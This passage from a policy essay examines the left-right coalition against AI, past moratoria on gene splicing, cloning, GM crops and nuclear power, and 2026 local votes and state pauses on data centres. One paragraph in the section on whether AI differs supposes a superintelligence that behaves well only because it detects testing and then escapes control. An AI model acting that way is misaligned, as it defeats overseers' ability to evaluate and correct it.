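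Critics on the right call the group artificial. The Daily Wire calls it "an ideological patchwork" and points out that one senior figure had worked to turn out voters for Kamala Harris. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* says that effective altruists founded the group and then withdrew from view. David Sacks called it "a censorship power play", and a source told Axios that nobody in the group has influence in the White House.

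The charge is largely right that Humans First didn't start as a spontaneous conservative movement, and the sudden change of label looks like marketing. But Kremer herself is a sincere and deeply committed supporter of the president. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that she helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.

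The other claim is that the group's opinions are foreign to the Republican base. Polls don't support that, since most Republicans are at least somewhat concerned about AI. A group can recruit a real leader with outside money and still find a real audience for her. The White House's disregard for Kremer also isn't good evidence of what Republican voters think.

Supporters of AI do something similar. According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*, the lobbying group Build American AI spent nearly half a million dollars on a "grassroots" list of supporters, gathered mostly through paid advertisements. On the other side, Public First Action says it is fighting "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor is Anthropic.

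### Democrats and the pause

Most leading Democrats have been much more cautious than Sanders. In August 2026 reporters asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates whether they supported his call for AI companies to stop building machines that humans can't control. About half didn't reply, only one answered directly, and none endorsed the call, as Otterbein and Thompson (2026) report in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*.

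They may have avoided the question because either answer could look foolish by 2028. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, did offer a criticism, saying, "A pause is fine — but then what?" He wanted to use the time to plan for America's energy needs. This is a sensible question about data centres, but it doesn't address the danger Sanders was talking about.

Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna, a congressman from California, were the only ones who supported even a pause on data centres. Others addressed particular complaints. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois revoked tax breaks for data centres, and Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona said communities shouldn't have to accept one they don't want. By late September, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland had published a plan to regulate AI, and Gavin Newsom of California had ordered faster work on independent oversight of AI companies.

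Even Democrats who support a moratorium disagree about how long it should last. Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator in New York, wanted three years and is trying to extend Governor Hochul's one-year moratorium. Some alumni of the Obama and Biden administrations have set up a group to define a centre-left position on AI, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026).

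People who fear extinction from AI and the Sanders wing sometimes back opposing candidates. In a North Carolina primary, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a political fund led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson supported the incumbent, Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won. Both sides wanted stricter rules for AI but disagreed on other issues.

### Extinction, climate and the remedy

Sanders takes the risk of extinction seriously, and this loses him some allies. Brian Merchant, a journalist who covers automation and labour, told Understanding AI that such talk was "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Many of them think AI companies exaggerate what their products can do. If so, warnings about superintelligence help the companies and distract from the layoffs and surveillance that workers already face.

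The distrust is mutual. In February 2026, Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears that AI could cause human extinction, went to a protest in Britain organised by Pause AI and a more left-wing group. He found it "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" and didn't want to add his support. Pause AI fears that AI is improving too fast, while the other group suspects that it is improving much more slowly than advertised.

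Bannon believes AI is dangerous, but his argument is openly religious, so a safer model might not reassure him. He told Blaze Media that "we are summoning the demon". Musk also used that phrase, and Sanders's bill quotes it, but Musk presumably meant it figuratively.

Left and right also differ over climate change, though less openly. Both complain about water and electricity bills, but Sanders also wants to protect the climate, which the Republican populists seldom mention. A new gas plant might satisfy a conservative who objects to the price of power while giving an environmentalist more to object to.

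They also favour different remedies:

- **Public ownership.** In June 2026 Sanders proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to pay for a national wealth fund. If the fund held their shares, the public would profit from AI, but it would also lose money whenever the government slowed those companies down. That sits badly with a ban.
- **Liability.** Hawley and the signers of the March declaration want people to be able to sue AI companies. The threat of a lawsuit should make companies more careful about harm to a child or a customer. It does much less about extinction, which would leave nobody to sue.
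- **Local control.** Rural opponents want their towns to decide about data centres. This answers a large part of the power objection, but it does nothing for people who fear extinction.
- **A ban.** Sanders and Casar would prohibit superintelligence permanently, with prison terms of up to 20 years.

Sanders and Casar's ban goes well beyond the October statement. Unlike the statement's prohibition, it has no conditions for being lifted, and its definition is wider. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill from Sanders' office, applies the ban to any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some of today's models arguably do that already, and the new agency would supervise the destruction of anything that qualified. Someone who signed the October statement because they eventually wanted a safe superintelligence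 could reasonably oppose this bill.

### A bill that tests the alliance

The data-centre moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March looks like an attempt to hold all these groups together. It would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres across the United States. It would cover any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling that AI chips often need.

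Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws meeting a list of conditions and had expressly ended the moratorium. The table lists the main conditions, with a guess about who would support or oppose each one based on people's stated positions.

| Condition for ending the halt | Attracts | Repels |
|---|---|---|
| Federal approval of AI products before release | People who fear extinction; Trump allies who want testing | Libertarians; developers of open models |
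| Protection against job losses, and shared wealth | Unions; progressives | Free-market conservatives |
| No increase in household electricity bills | Nearly everyone | Few people openly |
| No added harm to the climate or environment | Environmental groups | Republicans who favour gas power |
| Local power to approve or reject a site | Rural opponents | People who want to build faster |
| Union jobs and no public subsidies | Unions | Non-union builders; states that offer tax breaks |

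A farmer worried about his electricity bill has good reason to support the halt. But he would probably stop supporting it once Congress had dealt with electricity bills and given his county a veto, even if Congress had done nothing about dangerous models. Someone who fears human extinction would support the halt until the approval system worked, and might not care who built the data centre. Construction unions are in a difficult position because, under the legislation, they would lose work they could have now in return for a promise of good jobs later.

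In principle, the long list of conditions helps every faction. Each can keep the moratorium in place until Congress meets its demands, so each gains some leverage from conditions it doesn't care about. The climate condition could make the moratorium nearly permanent, since any data centre that draws power from a grid with coal or gas plants arguably makes climate change worse.

The same list makes the bill harder to pass. Bannon publicly supports the moratorium, even with its union clauses. Hawley said its sponsors were getting at "the real concern people have", but he didn't sign on. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Senate version attracted no co-sponsors and the House version 14, all Democrats. Bannon, a podcast host, can overlook the climate clause much more easily than a Republican senator who would have to vote for it.

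A shorter bill on electricity prices and local vetoes would probably win more Republicans. But it would offer very little to unions and people who fear extinction, so they would have less reason to campaign for it.

The moratorium would also ban exports of AI chips and computers to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has laws that meet all these conditions, so the ban would cut off Britain and Japan as well as China. For now, this would give Bannon the chip embargo he wants. But if China adopted similar protections, this particular ban would no longer apply to it. Sanders would count that as a success, but Bannon would lose his embargo.

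## How earlier campaigns to halt a technology ended

Left and right also joined forces in 2002, when they tried to ban human cloning. The US Congress never passed the ban, yet there is still no evidence that anyone has cloned a human being. A campaign can get most of what it wanted even if it loses the vote, while a successful campaign can push the technology into a neighboring country. The campaigns against gene splicing, cloning, genetically modified (GM) crops and nuclear power each ended differently, and the reasons help in judging how long a halt to AI might last.

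### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some worried that the modified bacteria might get out of the laboratory carrying resistance to antibiotics or genes from a cancer virus.

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. All other gene splicing could continue. They admitted in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Two of the signers, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had done some of the first experiments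 of this kind, so the request applied to their own work too.

Everyone complied with the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead under containment.

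The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment to match the estimated risk. The requirements ranged from little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench to airlocks, showers and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, still had to wait because no existing laboratory was safe enough.

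The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. Congress passed no law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules. Within a few years scientists had found that the dangers were minimal.

Berg's group wanted time to work out safeguards for gene splicing, and their moratorium gave them that time. Anyone who wanted gene splicing to stop for good would count the moratorium as a failure, but it is probably the best historical example of what AI researchers now call pacing.

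The dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was more about power. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for riskier experiments, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, held public hearings. Cambridge Day (2026) describes residents outside city hall with signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation". The council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium and later extended it by another three. The moratorium covered only experiments that needed the two highest levels of containment. In Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), a group of left-wing critics complained that the supposedly safer work continued and might be just as dangerous.

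The city also set up a review board of residents, including a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company. None of them had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months, heard both sides as a jury would, and unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules, with some local additions. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban failed in February 1977, and that he then voted for the rules with everyone else. Councillor Barbara Ackerman had warned that scientists would otherwise do the work "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

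About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in Cambridge. The residents objected to who held power over the research, and the city could address that without a ban by giving them a binding decision and a committee that still enforces it. A board that could only advise Harvard would probably not have satisfied them.

But Bob Neer, who later helped write the city's rules for companies, recalls that people took the willingness of Berg and other scientists to accept limits as an admission of guilt. AI executives who warn about their own products risk the same reaction.

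### Human cloning

Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and people soon asked whether somebody would clone a child. Religious conservatives objected that cloning treats human life as a product. Many also opposed cloning embryos for medical research, because researchers destroy the embryos to obtain stem cells.

Some people on the left wanted to ban both practices too. In The Nation's *Fusion Biopolitics*, the activist Jeremy Rifkin described a statement that 67 progressives had signed in January 2002. They feared that a market in eggs would tempt women into risky hormone treatment and that companies would patent embryos. Rifkin thought cloning would make having a child "the ultimate shopping experience". On the right, Wesley J. Smith welcomed these new allies in the Washington Examiner's *Strange Clonefellows* and hoped the two sides could put aside their differences over abortion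 long enough to win.

The American Prospect's *Sins of Petition* found several of Rifkin's signers having second thoughts. The historian Howard Zinn asked a reporter to explain the difference between stem cells and cloned embryos, then said he regretted signing. The political theorist Michael Walzer had signed a milder letter asking for a moratorium on research cloning, but decided that it brought him too close to Sam Brownback, the anti-abortion senator behind the total ban. The magazine favoured research cloning, but it was reporting the signers' own words. The National Journal reported that anti-abortion groups were "publicly downplaying their role" so that their left-wing allies could approach Democratic senators.

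Nearly everyone in Congress opposed cloning babies. The House passed a ban on all human cloning in 2001, but many senators wanted to ban only reproductive cloning and protect cloning for research. Each side preferred no law to the other side's, so neither ban became law.

Under George W. Bush, the President's Council on Bioethics had the same split. In its report *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), all 17 members opposed cloning to produce children. Seven would have allowed cloning for research with regulation, seven would have banned it and three wanted a moratorium. The ten who favored a ban or a moratorium proposed a permanent ban on cloning to produce children and a four-year moratorium on research cloning, but Congress enacted neither.

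Diplomats then repeated the argument at the United Nations. France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, but the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that it cover research as well. After four years the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which asks countries to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions (United Nations, 2005), so fewer than half of the 191 members voted for it. Britain, China and India voted against it even though all three opposed cloning babies. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, considered a treaty again from 2008 to 2011 and gave up (Langlois, 2017, *The global governance of human cloning*).

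The campaign for a general ban on human cloning failed, yet Lin (2026), in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*, reports no scientific evidence that anyone has cloned a human. National laws are part of the reason. France, Germany and Canada explicitly ban even the creation of cloned embryos, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* explains that the U.S. Food and Drug Administration claims authority over cloning a child and has said it would refuse permission on safety grounds.

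I doubt that laws are the main reason, however, since somebody could have tried it where there weren't any.

Cloning animals usually fails, and many of the clones that reach birth are ill, so no reputable doctor wants to try it on a woman and her baby. Very few people would want a clone anyway, because infertile couples can use IVF or donors, or adopt. Lorenzi reports in *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN* that 63 science academies themselves called for a ban, provided that research cloning stayed legal.

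Research cloning continued in some countries, and in 2013 scientists obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. By then they had less need of such cells, because in 2006 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka had turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, and a year later he and others did the same with human cells. The council had hoped that a moratorium would give scientists time to find such an alternative, but they found one without it.

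Gene-edited babies are a harder case than human cloning, because editing might spare a child a serious disease. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first ones in 2018 and went to prison for creating them. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) describes an American start-up, Origin Genomics, that aims to prove that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks. No comparable industry is pushing for human cloning.

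### GM crops

European opponents of GM crops included environmental groups, small farmers, and shoppers who had lost faith in food regulators during the mad cow crisis of the 1990s. Some objected to tampering with nature, some feared for wildlife or their own health, and others disliked the power of seed companies.

In October 1998 the European Union stopped approving new GM products, though it never formally adopted a moratorium. According to the finding summarised in InforMEA, a legal database, five member states, the European Commission or both had blocked approvals through action or inaction. *European Communities* (Howse and Horn, 2009) describes this as a political decision to wait for stricter rules. The EU then adopted rules on labelling and tracing GM food, and approvals resumed in 2004.

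The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization about Europe's moratorium on approving GM products. In 2006 a panel found that Europe had operated a general moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003 and had caused "undue delays", according to the USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe. The European Commission called the ruling obsolete because it had started approving products again. GMWatch's *Support the Worldwide Fight Against GMOs & the WTO* notes that environment ministers had voted in 2005 to keep several national bans.

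Farmers elsewhere expanded their GM crops from 27.8 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004, according to ISAAA (2020), a group that promotes agricultural biotechnology. The area reached a record 216 million hectares in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* (2026). Critics reply in Inf'OGM's *Global GMO acreage remains stagnant* that GM crops cover only 4.2% of the world's farmland and are mostly four species in a few countries. That is a fair correction to the industry's publicity, but the area is still about six times the size of Germany.

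European farmers still grow very little GM food. They can buy ordinary seed, supermarkets don't want to upset their customers, and most opponents in France and Germany say that no benefit would change their minds. The campaign was much less successful at keeping GM crops out of the food supply, since Europe imports millions of tonnes of GM soya to feed its animals.

### Nuclear power

In February 1975 winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl, in south-western Germany. The winegrowers, many of them conservative, feared that steam from the cooling towers would harm their grapes. The students were mostly on the left and worried about radiation and state power. The utility never built the station, and the movement that grew from such protests helped create the Green party.

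Germany's government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities in 2000 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed itself within months, after the Fukushima accident. It closed eight of the country's 17 reactors in 2011 and set dates for the rest. The last three shut in April 2023, a few months later than planned because Russia had cut off gas supplies to Germany. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59% of Germans thought closing them was wrong.

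The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to model how the grid would have run up to 2017 if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. They estimated that the closures cost society about €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly because people died from the extra air pollution.

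The closures also removed the risk of an accident. If an accident would cost €500 billion, well above Japan's official estimate for Fukushima, removing that risk would justify a cost of €5 billion a year only if the closed reactors had at least a 1% chance of an accident each year. The world has had two disasters on roughly that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, ten reactors have a 0.1% chance a year, so the closures cost about ten times the expected accident losses they prevented. Counting nuclear waste, or assuming that an accident in densely populated Germany would cost far more, would lower this ratio.

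Supporters of Germany's nuclear phase-out point out that renewable power grew from about 17% of the country's electricity use in 2010 to more than half in 2023. But if the reactors had kept running, the same wind and solar power could have replaced more coal.

Other countries changed their minds about nuclear power. Swedes voted for a phase-out in 1980, and their parliament lifted the ban on new reactors in 2010. Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003 and repealed it in 2025. Japan had no reactor running for nearly two years after September 2013, then began restarting them. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that higher electricity prices after Japan's shutdown led people to heat their homes less, and that the resulting deaths probably outnumbered those from the Fukushima accident itself. France kept its reactors and still gets about two-thirds of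 its electricity from them.

Germany's halt will be harder to undo, because the operators are dismantling the plants and have blown up some of the cooling towers.

### What made a halt last

Five conditions seem to matter to whether a halt succeeds: few people or companies do the work, outsiders can see them doing it, there is little profit in it, something else can take its place, and the experts agree to stop. In the table, "yes" means the condition favours a halt. The scores are rough judgements.

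| Technology | Few actors | Visible activity | Modest profit | Substitutes | Professional consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reproductive cloning | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GM crops in Europe | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Nuclear power in Germany | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but often dirtier | No |
| Frontier AI | Yes, for now | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
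| Data centres | No | Yes | No | Yes, on other sites | No |

The number of yeses doesn't predict how long a halt lasts. Gene splicing has as many as German nuclear power, but its halt was by far the shortest. Experts in the field had agreed to stop only until they had safeguards, and they badly wanted to continue. Profit also came quickly, since Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

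A halt seems to last when hardly anyone wants to do the thing, as with cloning a child, or when a government can easily see the activity and has the power to stop it, as with Germany's reactors. The second kind can survive lost profits and unhappy engineers, but it applies only within that country. Of the four technologies, only cloning and the riskiest gene splicing stopped more or less worldwide, and in both cases the scientists themselves agreed to stop. This is only a guide, because it rests on four cases and the conditions were chosen after the results were known.

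Frontier AI doesn't fit the first situation, because it already brings in tens of billions of dollars a year and governments want it as much as investors do. It fits the second better. Few companies can train a frontier model, and their sites are hard to hide, although inspectors would struggle to tell what a busy site was being used for. Today's models would also remain available during a pause, which would give most customers a tolerable substitute, though not a company trying to overtake its rivals.

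AI researchers have shown that they are willing to slow down, but less so than Berg's group was. More than a thousand AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, while Berg had only ten co-signers. Berg's group asked everyone, including themselves, to stop specific experiments immediately, whereas *Pacing the Frontier* asked the government to help develop tools for slowing down later. Berg's group also acted before anyone was making money from gene splicing, so nobody had to explain the delay to shareholders.

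Data centres resemble the power station at Wyhl in that neighbours can see the site, and a conservative farmer and a left-wing student can fight it together without agreeing about much else. But Germany had only 17 reactors to close and could close them with one national law. The United States has thousands of data centres and many developers, who can try the next county if one turns them down. Opponents should therefore find it very hard to win nationally, even if local victories are fairly easy.

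The cloning fight also shows the risk of broad bills. Almost everyone agreed on a narrow ban, but neither side would pass it without getting its way on whether to allow cloning for research. Sanders's moratorium has the same weakness, because it makes action on electricity prices, union jobs or dangerous models depend on agreement about all three. A bill restricting only the most dangerous systems might pass sooner, if its supporters could resist adding to it.

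### Is AI too different?

One could object that these precedents don't apply to AI because it differs so much from bacteria, maize and reactors. People use AI for almost everything, developers can copy a finished model in hours, and AI can help build its own successor, which a reactor can't do.

The objection is right about learning from experience. Berg's group could relax their rules because they tested weakened bacteria and found that the feared disasters didn't happen. If a superintelligence behaved well in tests because it detected that it was being tested, good results would be much less reassuring. And if it escaped control, nobody could tighten the rules afterwards. That makes it risky to assume that AI will turn out to be as safe as gene splicing did.

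It is also right about rivalry. No country thought it would lose a war because a neighbour allowed human cloning or GM maize. But many officials in Washington and Beijing think military power depends on AI, so they would expect a country that stopped to lose military power as well as money. Arms control is a closer comparison here, and the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows how badly an agreement can fail without inspections.

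But some of the differences make AI easier to halt. A biologist could splice genes in an ordinary laboratory with modest equipment, while training a frontier model takes a building that can draw as much power as a city. As long as that remains true, AI would be easier to inspect than gene splicing would have been. The objection is weakest for data centres, which need land, power and permission, as nuclear power stations do.

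## What opposition to AI has stopped so far

Data centres need local permission, and American voters have become very willing to refuse it. On November 3, 2026, people in 10 states voted on 41 local measures, and the industry lost 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). None of those votes stopped a company from training a model. Anthropic did have to withdraw its two best models for 19 days in June, but that was on the orders of a federal department.

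### Town votes

Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes. The VW Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026) reports that all 18 communities that voted chose to curb or ban data centres. Four of the votes were in Wilmington, where residents had petitioned to overturn the rezoning of four parcels for a $6 billion data centre. About 80% voted against the rezoning in each vote.

Residents of Piqua, a city of 20,000 people, went further. They prohibited data-centre development and recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, as Ali (2026) reports in *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners*. Meta plans a data centre there that could draw up to 1.4 gigawatts. The vote may not stop Meta, because American law often lets a developer finish a project if it had its permits and had started building before the ban.

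Other towns acted in advance. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, describes ten Ohio cities and villages that amended their charters against the largest data centres, some after seeing what had happened to their neighbours. Edgewater, Florida, also wrote a ban into its charter. In Maine, the conservative town of Dover-Foxcroft considered a six-month ban even though nobody was likely to build there, according to *Why this conservative Maine town is trying to ban data centers* (O'Connor, 2026). Such a ban has almost no effect on the town or on data centre construction.

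The industry's 40 defeats don't amount to 40 cancelled data centres, because some measures only add a condition. In the Ohio village of Perry, more than 87% of voters backed a requirement for data centres that accept tax incentives, but developers can still build there. They can also still build in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where residents voted 66% to 34% earlier in the year to make the city ask voters before it creates a large tax district of the kind that helps pay for such projects.

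The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for an extra review of industrial projects. The proposal covered such projects in general, so voters may have been thinking of other industries.

The towns that voted are also not a random sample, because opponents first had to get the question on the ballot. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes some attempts that failed. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents couldn't force a vote on a data centre's tax breaks. Wilmington's petitioners needed only 1,122 valid signatures, whereas a proposed ban across all of Ohio needed 413,487. Still, in an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, so a typical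 town would probably have voted similarly.

### Counting blocked projects

Most data center projects that fail never reach a ballot, because a council refuses the rezoning or the developer gives up. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups grew from 396 to 833 in the first three months of 2026.

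TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) cites Data Center Watch's second-quarter figures of 45 projects worth $68 billion. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports an estimated $64 billion of halted investment in the third quarter. These figures don't show a clear trend, because a count of cancellations can double while a count that includes delays falls.

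Data Center Watch's earlier summary, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered two years in which opponents blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed $46 billion. If the proportions were the same in early 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion of the $130 billion and delayed the rest, which may still go ahead.

These values also come from developers' announcements, and developers build less than they announce. Data Center Watch sells its full reports to people who worry about opposition, so it has some reason to make the opposition look large.

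Opponents may also get credit for delays they didn't cause. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) describes a report by the data company Sightline Climate, which found that up to half of the world's data-centre projects due in 2026 could be late. Up to 11 gigawatts of that capacity showed no sign of construction. Local opposition was one reason, but so were shortages of power and grid equipment. A developer who can't get a transformer until next year would have to wait even if the planning board approved the project immediately.

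### Maine's veto and New York's pause

In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on new data centres, which would have blocked those above 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it. In *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, she called a moratorium "appropriate" and said she would have signed one that exempted one project, a $550 million data centre at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay.

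The mill had provided an estimated 22% of Jay's tax base. Mills expected the data centre to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, and to reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and power lines. Melanie Sachs, who sponsored the bill and whose father had worked at the mill, replied that nobody had shown her proof. As Budion (2026) reports in *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*, Sachs found that some of the permits Mills mentioned were for an earlier project that wasn't a data centre.

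Mills also cited letters of support from the town and county. O'Connor (2026), in *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'*, found emails in which the developer asked for such letters. The requests make the letters weaker evidence of local support, but a town that has lost its main employer could easily have meant what it wrote.

The House voted 72–65 to override the veto, short of the required two-thirds, or 92 votes. The Senate voted 20–11 to sustain it, according to Kail, in *Maine Legislature fails to reverse Janet Mills' veto of data center ban*. Opponents did get two smaller measures from Mills, who signed a law that bars data centres from the state's business tax incentives and set up a council to study them. They may still get the moratorium, because Maine's incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause.

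New York's Governor Hochul issued an executive order on July 14. Her announcement, WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, describes a pause of up to a year in state environmental permits for only the largest data centres, known as hyperscale. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the affected projects at $10 billion.

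The order is weaker than a bill the legislature had just passed (The Post-Journal, *Hochul to sign less restrictive data center delay*, 2026). Business groups still warned that it could hurt the state (Hughes and Chayes, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*, 2026).

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez wants to extend the pause. Whether that makes sense depends on the pause's purpose. Hochul says she needs the year to write rules that protect electricity customers and the environment, and her plan includes a way for towns to collect millions from new development. If the purpose is to write those rules, construction should resume once they are ready. Someone who simply wants fewer data centres in New York has reason to keep extending the pause.

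Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, vetoed his state's data-centre rules. *Gov. Scott vetoed state regulations on data centers* (Robinson, 2026) reports that one of his deputies later urged Congress to pass similar ones. The two positions are arguably consistent, since a national rule would prevent developers from moving to the next state. It would also let a governor favour regulation without imposing it himself.

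### The new governors

The November elections could matter more than any of these measures. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) reports that the newly elected Democratic governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia have all promised moratoriums on new data centres. Democrats also won control of Georgia's utility commission, which oversees electricity rates, for the first time since 1996.

The biggest test is in Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, told the state's environmental regulator on September 21 to halt data-centre permits. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who blamed him for the speed of construction. Hinojosa wants a moratorium until Texas has new laws on property rights, air, water and power. Legislators could pass them in a session that finishes in mid-2027, so the moratorium could be quite short. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data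 centres hold about 45% of the country's planned capacity.

So far these are mostly promises. A new governor may find, as Mills did, that there is one project she would like to keep.

### Congress

Congress hasn't passed the bill by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez to halt data-centre construction nationwide or the bill by Sanders and Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, so neither has stopped anything. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describes the superintelligence bill as a response to security failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

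Opponents of AI companies have had more success blocking laws than passing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop the proposed ban on state AI laws. President Trump later backed such a ban, and the office of Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged Senate Democrats to vote against the annual defence bill if it included one. Congress left the ban out, and Trump relied on his executive order instead.

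Winning that fight preserved the states' power to regulate developers, but it didn't slow the development of any model. The Baltimore radio station WCBM reports that many Republicans still want a single set of federal standards to replace state ones.

Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress in January 2027. In June they were divided between compromise with Republicans and sweeping rules of their own, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Semafor reported that a bipartisan safety bill was gaining support in the Senate while progressives wanted something stricter. Representative Ro Khanna, for example, called for a new federal agency, certification of new models, and criminal penalties for companies.

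Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026), an Associated Press report from December 4, shows that Democrats still regarded AI's rapid growth as a reason to act. Proposals for action differ greatly. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio wants one "mega" bill on how companies build data centres, which would deal with electricity costs, water use and secrecy. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Sanders has declared a national emergency over AI and wants to pause advanced AI altogether.

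An intermediate proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in July. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off (Office of Representative Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against a system that might cause a catastrophe.

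Trump can veto any of these bills until January 2029, and Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override him. But the new majority can hold hearings without his permission. Senator Markey has said that technology executives will have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Subpoenas can't halt a training run, but they could produce evidence that persuades some Republicans to vote for a law.

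### Limits in other countries

Several governments restricted data centres before any American state did. In 2021 Ireland's energy regulator tightened the rules for connecting them to the grid, and the grid operator in effect stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. But companies with existing contracts kept expanding, and data centres' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024. In December 2025 the regulator instead began requiring new centres to provide generation or storage to match their demand and to get most of their electricity from Irish renewables.

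In 2019, Amsterdam and a neighbouring municipality stopped approving data centres for about a year. The Dutch government imposed a nine-month halt on the largest ones in 2022, and has since confined them to a few places in the north of the country. In the town of Zeewolde, the council approved an enormous Meta data centre in December 2021. A party that opposed the project won the local election three months later, and Meta gave up the plan that summer.

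Opposition can also change a project's design. After a Chilean court partly reversed Google's permit for a data centre near Santiago, the company said it would start again with computers cooled by air instead of water.

Singapore's pause on new data centres, from 2019 to 2022, is the clearest case of a restriction that moved construction elsewhere. It saved land and electricity in Singapore, but developers turned to Johor, the part of Malaysia just across the strait. Johor had hardly any data centres in 2021 and soon became one of the fastest-growing markets in Asia.

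### Where the computing power went

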